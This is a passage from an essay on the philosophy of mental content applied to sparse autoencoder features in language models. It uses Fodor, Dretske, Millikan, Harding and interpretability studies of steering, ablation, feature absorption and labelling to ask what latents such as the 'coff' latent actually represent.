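2. If anything other than an X causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs would cause the state even if it did not.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a fact about how the responses arose.

The condition about the present moment deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean food. Once the dog has learned the response, the bell's effect no longer depends from moment to moment on the effect of food. Likewise, a feature's response to a rare word may have developed from its response to a common one early in training, but that history alone would not make the response to the rare word an error.

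Critics have found cases that the conditions handle badly. Electrodes in the brain could trigger the "horse" state whether or not horses do, which breaks the second condition. A researcher can do the same to a language model by steering it, which means setting a latent to a chosen value regardless of the text. The simplest repair is to count only causes that act through the input. Jade is another difficult case. People gave the name to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, when nobody could tell them apart. Anything that stopped one from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too, so neither response depended asymmetrically on the other. Under the conditions, the thought therefore means neither mineral and, by a similar argument, does not mean jade either.

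The theory may also be circular. Brain states have many possible physical causes, and it is hard to see why cows would cause a particular brain state only because horses do, unless that state already means "horse". *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor can't defend the theory by considering only imagined cases in which his conditions hold. It is likewise an open question how many real neural network features meet those conditions.

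### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues examined public SAEs for the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, with labels written by a language model. Latent 30028 in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". It was not active on an ordinary passage about a barista making coffee, because the tokenizer treats "coffee" as a single token without splitting off "coff".

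When Ronge and colleagues steered the latent strongly downwards, the model completed "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the" with "casket" instead of its usual "coffin". On the prompt "My favorite drink is", moderate upward steering left the usual answer, a margarita, unchanged. Stronger steering changed it to coffee, and the strongest made the model repeat "Coffe". The researchers concluded that the latent refers to the token "coff" and not to coffee. They found something similar in a latent labelled as being about Morocco, which was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Steering it upwards made the model write about the morning.

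On Fodor's theory, the coffin response is an error only if it depends on a response to coffee and not the reverse. But the latent barely responds to coffee. Its closest response is to "coffeeshop", which comes from the same token, "coff", as its response to "coffin". Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation vector at "coff" can reflect the words before it but not the letters after it. If "coff" stopped activating the latent, both responses would disappear. As in the jade case, the latent means neither coffee nor coffins.

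The token "coff" is a better candidate for what the latent represents. Coffins activate the latent only because "coffin" contains "coff". If English spelled the word differently, the latent would stop responding to coffins but would still respond to "coff". So by Fodor's conditions the latent represents the token, which means its activity on "coffin" is correct and the label is wrong. The test passage supports this, because the latent was active on "coffin" even though the previous two sentences had made clear that the subject was coffins, not coffee.

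Latent 9463 in layer 18 is a more likely example of real error. Its label is "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it is active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, but also on part of the nonsense word "Covfefe". Nobody would propose the label "coffee or covfefe". The latent probably responds to "Covfefe" because the word resembles "coffee", in which case that response depends on its response to coffee in the way Fodor requires.

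### Testing for dependence

Researchers can't change the laws that govern a brain, but they can change the weights of a network. The simplest version of the test works on the latent's encoder direction e. Let u be the model's typical activation vector on coffee and v its vector on "Covfefe", both scaled to length 1, and let ρ = u · v measure how similar they are. Ignoring the encoder's offset, the latent's responses are

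a = e · u to coffee, and b = e · v to "Covfefe"

The smallest change to e that removes the response to coffee is to subtract a u from it. The response to "Covfefe" then becomes

(e − a u) · v = b − aρ

By the same reasoning, removing the response to "Covfefe" leaves a response of a − bρ to coffee. The table gives invented values for a latent that responds to coffee and to something else.

| | a | b | ρ | Other response once coffee is removed | Coffee response once the other is removed |
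|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other input resembles coffee | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| The responses are separate | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| The responses share a cause | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the top row shows Fodor's asymmetry. There, the latent responds to the other input only because it responds to coffee, so that response counts as an error. In the middle row, "coffee or the other thing" would be a fair label. The bottom row is a case like "coff" or jade. The example also helps with the worry about circularity, because the asymmetry comes from the overlap between two vectors, and we can identify it without assuming that the latent already means anything.

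However, e is part of the autoencoder, not the model. To test the model, researchers would have to edit its weights so that coffee no longer moved its activation vectors in the latent's direction, while changing as little else as possible. They would then check the response to "Covfefe", and repeat the experiment with the two swapped. The result might depend on where they made the edit. Disabling a token in the first layer could remove both responses, while an edit just before layer 18 might remove only one. Fodor's theory does not specify which edit is right, so the evidence would be strongest if several edits gave the same result.

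### What a feature is for

A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. The thumping noise it makes is not its function, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping and not the noise. Karen Neander, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the function of a living thing's part as whatever such parts did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

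Function-based theories of content, also called teleosemantic theories, use this idea to explain error. On Dretske's later view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can't indicate something false, but it misrepresents when it fails to perform its function. Ruth Millikan, who developed another early version, focuses more on the systems that use the state. In the dialogue, John proposes that a vector in a neural network represents horses if training optimised it to be active when horses are present. Researchers would therefore have to study what training rewarded as well as what the finished network does.

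On these theories a feature can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that missing a predator costs an animal nine times as much as a false alarm. If p is the probability that a predator is there, raising the alarm is worthwhile when

p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1, that is, when p > 0.1

In the most doubtful cases, such an alarm would be wrong nine times out of ten even when working correctly, so low precision alone does not show that a feature's label is wrong.

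The disjunction problem can return as a question about functions. Suppose rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Fodor argued that natural selection could equally have favoured neurons for detecting things that look like dogs. Millikan and Neander replied that the neurons helped because they protected rabbits from dogs, since things that only look like dogs don't eat rabbits. This reply is harder to apply to a language model. Coffee and coffins affect its training loss only through text, so a feature may be useful just because it detects certain tokens.

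Dretske's own example was marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If a bar magnet draws them up to their deaths, they have misrepresented where the safe sediment is if the magnets' function is to indicate it, but not if their function is only to indicate magnetic north. Dretske suggested that an animal represents the more distant condition if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearby signals would then cover everything its state responds to. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so there is always a complete list in the end. A language model's training also stops, usually before anyone starts to use the model.

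Dretske also proposed that learning fixes a state's meaning, so that later responses to anything else are errors. Fodor objected that a student who learns to recognise dogs and then mistakes a fox for one would have done the same during the lessons if a fox had appeared. The student could therefore equally be said to have learned "dog or fox". The same objection applies to any kind of input missing from a model's training data.

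A reader of the dialogue suggested looking to the future instead, and counting a response as a malfunction if later selection or learning would remove it. Perhaps nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so evolution never discouraged the response. But a friend may say, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the response will disappear. Researchers could test this in a network by checking whether further training on a text would reduce the feature's activity there. Training generally would reduce it if less activity meant a lower loss, so this proposal comes close to treating errors as bad predictions. However, it makes a feature's present meaning depend on training that may never happen, and two developers could train the same model in different ways.

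### Swampman

If content depends on history, two identical things can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original but has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that his thoughts still have content, and lists the theories of Millikan, David Papineau, Dretske and Neander among its targets. Defenders of such theories can answer that they are trying to discover what representation is, and that everyday intuitions about it could be wrong, as they could be about water.

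The equivalent for AI would be a random number generator that happened to produce the exact weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. An ordinary copy is different because its weights come from training. The random network would give the same results as the trained one on every test, and the same latent would be active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge. A strictly historical theory implies that the latent represents the bridge in the trained network and nothing in the random one. This will never happen in practice, but it shows that on such a theory no experiment on a finished network could fully establish what its features mean.

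Nicholas Shea's theory reduces the gap. As Landau and Keren explain it, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. They acquire it as he interacts with the world, learns from feedback, and develops stable ways of acting that succeed. Evolution is therefore only one source of functions, alongside learning and design. This fits language models much better, since they never evolved but have been trained extensively. The random network would still be a problem if its weights stayed fixed, because it could never learn from feedback and so might never acquire content this way.

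### Does training select features?

Function-based theories apply to features only if training shaped the features themselves. One reader of the dialogue doubted that training does this. A network could recognise objects perfectly using parts that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", provided there were enough of them in the right arrangement. Training rewards the network's output, so nothing requires each part to detect one sensible thing. Another reader pointed out that a network could perform well with a faulty cat detector if later parts of the network corrected its mistakes.

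Fodor raised a related doubt about evolution. Natural selection may explain the brain's size or why it has a region for recognising faces, but it probably did not select individual representations. If it had, people would be born with ideas of skyscrapers and film stars.

The comparison with hearts suggests that these arguments prove too much. Natural selection acts on whole animals, yet hearts have a function because of what they contribute to the animals' survival. Training also acts on parts more directly than evolution does. At each step it works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. If a weight w affects the loss L through features f₁, f₂ and so on, then

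∂L/∂w = Σᵢ (∂L/∂fᵢ) (∂fᵢ/∂w)

and training moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers L. The term ∂L/∂fᵢ is the effect on the loss of a little more activity in one feature. If more activity in that feature would improve the prediction on some text, it contributes a push on the weights towards making the feature more active there. No separate score for features is needed.

This is selection only in a loose sense, since training adjusts one network and does not choose among many. But some philosophers already count brain processes that keep useful connections and discard others as selection. The features also fit the basic idea of a function, because they exist because of what they do.

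Training therefore probably gives features functions, but those functions need not match simple labels. How training changes each feature depends on what the other features are doing at the time. If another part of the network already handles submarines, a horse feature can respond to them without making the network's predictions worse. The tarantula example is best read as an objection to simple labels, not to functions. One test would be to retrain a small model without any text about coffins. If a feature still responded to the word, its usefulness on such text could not explain the response. A reader of the dialogue also suggested training toy models on noisy signals, with rewards that favour false alarms over misses, to see how an imperfect detector works internally.

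None of this applies directly to latents, because the autoencoder that produces them is trained separately from the model. A latent can therefore have faults that the model does not have.

### Errors of the model and faults of the autoencoder

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example of such a fault. The study tested Gemma 2 2B on naming the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. Latent 6510 in one of the model's SAEs seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But the latent was not active on the word "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter.

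Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" instead. To find out what it contributed, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to detect words that start with S, which gave them a direction in activation space for that property. Latent 1085 pointed only slightly in this direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510 did. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on the words it responds to, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the rebuilt vector.

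The researchers then ablated the latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right letter over the others. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. So the model had represented the first letter correctly, and the autoencoder had put that information in an unexpected latent.

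This is feature absorption, the effect that can leave a latent for mathematics inactive on algebra. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so the autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by building the general direction into the specific latent and leaving the general latent off. In logical terms, the two latents come to respond to

latent 6510: starts with S, and is not "short"

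latent 1085: is "short"

and the direction of latent 1085 stands for "short" and "starts with S" together.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They used four directions at right angles to each other, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When they made one of the rarer directions occur only together with the common one, the latent for the common direction switched off whenever the rarer one was present. The experiment involved no language model, so the autoencoder alone caused this gap.

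Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser ones. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases in which the general latent was completely inactive and a single other latent clearly took over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also covers partial absorption, in which the general latent is still weakly active. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench directly measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction, whereas Chanin and colleagues used ablation. Ablation stops working in Gemma's later layers, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

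These experiments suggest a way to diagnose an unexpected response: compare the latent with a probe and with the model's own answer.

| Word | Latent for "starts with S" | Probe | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | Inactive | Detects S | S | Fault of the autoencoder |
| Starts with S | Inactive | Does not detect S | Another letter | Error in the model's representation |
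| Starts with S | Inactive | Detects S | Another letter | The model fails to use what it represents |
| Does not start with S | Active | Does not detect S | The right letter | Stray activity, or a wrong label |
| Does not start with S | Active | Detects S | S | Error in the model's representation |

The coffin case belongs in the row for stray activity and wrong labels. Llama showed no sign of confusing coffins with drinks. Without steering, it continued the funeral prompt by having the coffin go into a grave. It also represented coffee elsewhere, since seven other latents in the same layer have labels that mention it. A wrong label is a better explanation than stray activity because the latent responded so consistently to "coff".

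Spelling is an unusually easy subject for this method because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. For most properties, researchers have to train the probe on examples they have labeled, which may leave out difficult cases. A probe trained only on daylight photographs of horses might well respond to cows at night, and researchers would then have to work out whether it detected horses or "horses or cows at night".

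## Whether a feature's effects help to fix its meaning

A probe may distinguish horses from cows using a model's activation vectors even if the rest of the model doesn't use the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether the vectors would then represent horses. On one view, a state's content depends only on what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On another, it also depends on how the rest of the system uses the state.

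*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the first view, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, because representing something is just a matter of carrying information about it. This view also lets content stay the same when its effects vary. The same thought, that it is raining, makes one person take an umbrella and another stay at home. Similarly, activity in a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might lead a model to write about fog after one prompt and about engineering after another.

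The main argument for the second view is that we describe systems as representing things in order to explain what they do. If a state has no effects, saying what it represents explains nothing about the system's behaviour.

### Information, usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues sort existing ideas about representation into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. At the third, the system must actually use the information, so that the state affects what the system does.

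The signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but not in a usable format, because the brain must process them much further before a simple decoder could identify the objects. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format, but the texture is useless if the rat only needs to find the cheese. An SAE's latents meet the format requirement almost automatically, because the encoder computes each one's activity from a single dot product. Whether the information is useful and whether the model uses it are still open questions.

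The second level offers another way to identify errors. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces also responds to an electric outlet that looks like a face. At the first level, the area represents "face or outlet". At the second, if the area's task is to help identify other people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. Baker and colleagues say that the levels suit different research, and do not claim that the higher ones are more correct. To detect deception, a researcher may need only a state that reliably carries information about it, but changing the model's behaviour requires a state that the model uses.

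### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding gives three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents a property of its input. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activity to misrepresent the property. She takes these criteria from widely shared ideas in philosophy and turns each into a test. For each test, she divides the network at one layer. The earlier part turns the input into an activation vector h, and the later part turns h into an output.

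Her test for information is a successful probe. Let Z be a property such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The information that h carries about Z has a lower limit:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's average loss)

The inequality holds because the probe's average loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences would then show that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number.

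To test for use, a researcher changes h so that it carries less information about the property Z and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract this information, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe for Z less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change moves both to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using the subject's grammatical number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

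The test for misrepresentation works the other way round: it corrects a suspected error. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes h until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, h had misrepresented the word. This test is more informative than comparing a latent with a probe and with the model's answer, because it shows whether the suspected error caused the wrong answer.

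No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, and Harding presents the tests as ideals that real experiments approach to different degrees. Some properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no change to h affects one without the other. Harding suggests that in such cases there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the network represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the third of the three criteria redundant for its own account of belief.

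A test of use that measures only whether performance gets worse can miss a representation that is being used. In Yetman's example, a traveller who lines up a map's compass backwards reliably goes the wrong way. The map still represents the streets, and the traveller's route depends on it, but taking it away might improve the traveller's navigation. Checking whether the output changes in a way that fits the supposed content, for better or worse, would avoid this problem.

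### Removing, swapping and adding activity

Researchers mostly approximate these tests with three kinds of intervention. The simplest is ablation. They run the model on a prompt, record a latent's activity at some position, subtract its contribution from the activation vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Any difference in the output is then due to that contribution. Some studies instead replace h with the SAE's reconstruction without the latent, but this also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

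Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. Munigety used it to find out which parts of GPT-2 small carry the recipient's name in prompts where one person gives another an object. He ran the model on a "clean" prompt and saved its activity, then ran it on a "corrupt" prompt with different names. In a third run, he used the corrupt prompt again but replaced the activity of one component with its saved value. He measured the answer by the logit difference Δ, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The effect of a patch is

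recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupt) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupt)

so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it fully restored the clean answer. One attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer) had a recovery of 1.02. Another had −0.54, which means that patching it moved the answer the wrong way. Patching can therefore show where a network carries information, but it doesn't by itself show what the activity represents.

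Steering instead sets the latent to a chosen value a:

h′ = h + (a − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

In the experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the latent's activity was set to ten times its normal maximum. Sonnet then identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, not as the Brooklyn Bridge. This favours the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the bridge's name" over "large suspension bridges". It is weaker evidence against "San Francisco landmarks, with the bridge foremost", because strong activity in a latent with that meaning might well produce the bridge too.

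### Unnatural activity

Setting a latent to ten times its normal maximum moves the activation vector further in one direction than ordinary text ever does. Training never adjusted the later layers to handle such vectors, so those layers' response may reveal little about the latent's usual role. Strong steering can also degrade the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent that made Gemma 2 write "her hair a mess" at moderate strength but repeat "hair" endlessly at high strength.

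One reply is that broken models usually produce repetition or nonsense, whereas Sonnet gave a coherent answer about one particular bridge, which random damage would be unlikely to cause. This shows that the latent's direction has something to do with the bridge, but not that the latent's normal activity has the same effect on a smaller scale.

A better reply is to compare weak and strong steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steered by a quarter of a standard deviation of normal activity, which typically changed the probability of an answer by less than 0.1%, and also steered 40 times as strongly. An attribution score, which estimates the effect of steering, had the same sign as the effect of the strong steering in 712 of 756 task-direction pairs, and in 379 of 380 pairs from another selection. So strong steering does not usually turn a helpful effect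 into a harmful one. Agreement in sign is a modest standard, though, because a latent could make the same answer more likely for different reasons at different strengths.

Researchers can also avoid extreme values by using ablation or patching. Most latents are inactive on most tokens, so ablation sets a latent to a value it often has, and patching uses values from a real run. Both can still create unusual combinations, such as a latent for bridges being inactive while the rest of the vector suggests a bridge. Ablation also has a weakness that steering lacks. Removing a latent that the model normally uses may have little effect if other parts of the network can do the same job.

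### Labels based on outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label latents and neurons by the tokens they make more or less likely. Their first method, VocabProj, needs only one matrix multiplication:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm rescales it as the model's final step would, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's last activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. The calculation leaves out what the layers in between do with the feature.

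The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, run it again with the feature held at a high value, and find the tokens whose scores change most on average. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a label.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a label against inputs by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. They tested a label against outputs by steering the feature, steering two other features chosen at random, and asking a judge model which of the three resulting sets of texts fitted the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time. They set the strength of steering by how much it changed the model's predictions,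 so that different features had effects of similar size.

Labels based on activating examples generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test. For neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, labels from examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2's residual stream, labels from examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Labels that combined examples with TokenChange passed 62% of the time. These pass rates probably overstate how exact the labels are, because texts produced by two random features are easy to rule out. A label as broad as "geography" might be enough to pick out the text produced by a latent for bridges.

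Output-based labels also helped the researchers find inputs that activate latents. They sampled 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, then wrote prompts using the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. In most of these cases, a single token after the model's usual starting marker was enough. This suggests that a latent's effects are often related to the inputs that activate it.

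### Labels based on weights alone

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as the part that detects and its decoder as the part that generates. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use this division to describe latents without running the model on any text. They identify the tokens that would activate a latent by comparing its encoder direction with the vectors the model assigns to input tokens. They identify the output tokens it would promote by comparing its decoder direction with the matrix W_U, as in VocabProj.

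The researchers count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's vectors, and if its influence is concentrated on few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of Gemma 2's latents promote a clear group of tokens, with more of them in the first and last layers than in the middle. The exact share means little because the researchers chose the cut-offs, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied them.

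Llama 3.1 8B shows a sharper division. In its early layers, many latents match a clear group of input tokens, but almost none promote a clear group of output tokens. In its last layer, more than half promote a clear group of output tokens. Gemma does not show this division, probably because it uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. VocabProj is therefore harder to interpret for Gemma, because the tokens that an early latent seems to promote may be the ones that activate it.

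Many latents without a clear group of tokens may still have a specific function. Liu and Deng identified some that affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Ablating latents expected to control attention queries changed attention at least 43 times as much, in the typical comparison, as ablating similar latents without this role. A label such as "makes a pronoun attend to an earlier name" would describe what such a latent does, even if no list of tokens could, but it would not by itself specify what the latent represents.

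The descriptions require no activation data, but Liu and Deng used activating text to check them. They ablated 100 semantic latents in each of several layers, using the prompt that activated each latent most strongly. In at least 88% of comparisons, ablating the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than ablating a matched non-semantic latent did.

### Selective latents with small effects

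The dispute between the two views of content would matter less in practice if the latents that respond most selectively to a property also had the largest effects. Munigety tested this in GPT-2 small, using latents that respond when a certain person is about to be named as the recipient. For each of ten latents, he divided its average activity when that person was the recipient by its average activity when that person was the giver. He then ablated the latent and measured the fall in the logit difference.

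The latent for "Sid" was 322 times as active when Sid was the recipient, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34, whereas ablating the latent for "Jane", which was only 19 times as active when Jane was the recipient, lowered it by 1.16. Over all ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time in a sample of ten, and this one depends heavily on two latents with very large selectivity ratios. The rank correlation was −0.41. The latent for "Dan" was the least selective, and its effect was also small. These results show that a very selective latent can have a modest effect, but they give little reason to expect that more selective latents usually matter less.

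Ablating several latents together also had little effect. Munigety removed fifteen name latents at once, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Either the model has other ways to carry the name, or these latents capture only part of how it does this.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives broader evidence that statistical scores are a poor guide to effects. It compared the coefficients used to select directions with the measured effects of steering along them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and in four sets of results they had the opposite sign for between 21% and 50% of pairs. At 50%, the coefficient was no better than chance at predicting whether steering would make the answer more or less likely.

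### When inputs and outputs suggest different labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from examples with labels from VocabProj for 100 of Gemma's latents, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. So for about a third of these latents, someone who saw only the inputs would have given a quite different label from someone who saw only the outputs.

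Arad and colleagues describe two clear cases in Gemma 2. A latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", but steering it strongly makes the model repeat "school" rather than write "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", but none of the tokens that activate it most strongly is a form of that word. Across the model, latents in early layers tended to match the tokens that activated them, those in late layers tended to match the tokens they promoted, and few latents matched both.

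The first latent most naturally means "primary". Its effect is what we would expect if the later layers treated the previous word as "primary", since "school" often comes next. "School" describes what the model does with the information, much as "take an umbrella" describes what someone does on learning that it is raining. In some output tests, researchers look for the label's own topic in the steered text, so they may reject a correct label because the model wrote what usually follows the topic.

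For the "hair" latent, a label that describes a prediction seems better, such as "a word for hair is about to appear". This label can be true or false, because the next word of an existing text either is or isn't about hair. But the next word can't have caused the latent's activity, so Fodor's basic formula, on which a symbol expresses what causes it, rules out this content. The content fits Dretske's theory better. A barometer carries information about a coming storm, although the storm doesn't move its needle, because low pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Similarly, earlier words can both activate the latent and make "hair" likely to follow.

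The comparison with a barometer fails when the model writes the text itself, because the latent's activity then helps to produce the word it predicts. Yetman distinguishes states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, from states that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires, and limits his account to the first kind. A latent that promotes "hair" seems closer to a belief when the model processes a user's text and closer to an intention when the model writes a reply.

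The third possibility is that a feature's content includes both what activates it and what it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. They interpret it as promoting the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". This tells a researcher more than either "business competition" or "war" would. A drawback is that it is less clear what counts as an error. If the feature is active on a report about rival supermarkets and nothing warlike follows, it has responded to the right kind of input but made a poor prediction.

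Harding's criteria also make a combined label harder to justify. They require a feature to carry information about a property and the network to use information about that same property. Carrying information about business and promoting words about war does not meet this requirement. The feature might still meet it if both roles involve a single property, such as "a rivalry that the writer is about to describe as a war". Researchers could test this by checking whether the feature is active before "bidding war" but inactive in a dull report on profits and before "civil war".

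A conflict between labels can suggest new inputs to test, as it does for another of Gemma's latents. This latent's activating examples led to the label "references to political events and milestones", but the tokens it promotes concern days, weeks and months. Perhaps it is active just before a date, and the examples happened to be political because news reports contain many dates. The table gives three invented openings and what each label predicts for them. In the full text, the first two openings are each followed by a month.

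| Opening | Political events | A date comes next | A date comes next in a political text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament was dissolved in early | active | active | active |
| Plant the tulip bulbs in early | silent | active | silent |
| Parliament voted to reject the | active | silent | silent |

If the latent were active only on the first two openings, the label based on outputs would be right, and the political examples would have misled the explainer. If it were active only on the first, its content would have both parts. Ablating the latent should then make a month less likely after the first opening, which would show that the model uses the information.

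This approach works only when one property explains both the inputs and the effects. For the 13 latents whose labels had no clear relation, there may be no such property. Joining the labels with "and" would describe what activates each latent and what it promotes, but it would give no reason to think the latent represents anything.

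## Whether a feature represents a word or the thing it names

The words "Golden Gate Bridge" activate the bridge latent, and so, less directly, does the bridge. Someone sees the bridge or reads about it and writes a passage. A program cuts the passage into tokens, and the model's layers turn the tokens into a vector that lies far along the latent's direction:

bridge → writer → text → tokens → activation

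Each step causes the next, so every earlier step in the chain is a cause of the activation. If a feature represents what causes it, something has to determine which of these causes it represents. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same problem for human mental states. A dog causes an image on the retina, which causes a mental state, and a theory has to explain why that state means "dog" and not "retinal projection of a dog". Philosophers call this the distality problem. In the feature's case, the tokens are proximal (nearby) causes and the bridge is a distal (remote) one.

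### Four candidates

Latent 31164353 might represent a string such as "Golden Gate Bridge", the topic of the passage, San Francisco landmarks in general, or the bridge itself. The string, the topic and the bridge are at different points on the chain from the text to the thing it names. "San Francisco landmark" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" both describe the thing named, and differ only in how they classify it.

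Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses the example of a toad with brain cells that respond to worms to separate the two disputes. Philosophers disagree about whether the cells represent a worm, an edible snack, or a small object moving parallel to its longest axis. On all three views, the toad represents something in front of it. The distality problem is to explain why it doesn't represent its own retina instead.

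The topic is a less clear case. It is a property of the passage, so it is closer to the model's input than the bridge is. But a passage has this topic only because of its relation to the bridge, and no fixed list of characters defines that relation. The content of a feature that represents the topic therefore involves the bridge. The other three candidates differ more from a string than they do from each other.

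### Why probabilities do not settle it

One might hope to choose between the candidates by measuring how well each one predicts the feature's activity, or how well the activity predicts each one. Both rules go wrong. Let F stand for the feature's being active. Suppose we choose the cause that F makes most probable. Since

P(bridge or Alcatraz | F) ≥ P(bridge | F)

the broader candidate never loses. This is the disjunction problem again. Suppose instead that we choose the cause that makes F most probable, and that the bridge affects the feature only through one string s. Then

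P(F | bridge) = P(s | bridge) P(F | s) + P(no s | bridge) P(F | no s)

The right-hand side is an average of P(F | s) and the smaller number P(F | no s), so it can't exceed P(F | s). F is therefore at least as likely given the string as given the bridge.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight rules of this kind and 240 combinations of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both, even though a rule passed if it gave the right answer for just one set of probabilities. They were writing about perceptual beliefs, but their result suggests that correlations between a feature and its possible causes, however carefully measured, will not settle what the feature represents without some further principle.

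Fodor also required asymmetric dependence. When the bridge affects the feature only through the string, the bridge would lose its effect if the string stopped activating the feature. But if people renamed the bridge, the old string would still activate the feature. The bridge's effect therefore depends on the string's and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the feature represents the string.

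Adding more routes creates a different problem for Fodor. If a French name and a photograph also activate the feature, the bridge can still affect it when the English name no longer does. The bridge's effect then doesn't depend on any one signal, and the signals' effects don't depend on the bridge's. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* concludes that such cases may have no fundamental law on which all the others depend, in which case the feature has no meaning under Fodor's conditions.

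### Dretske's argument from several routes

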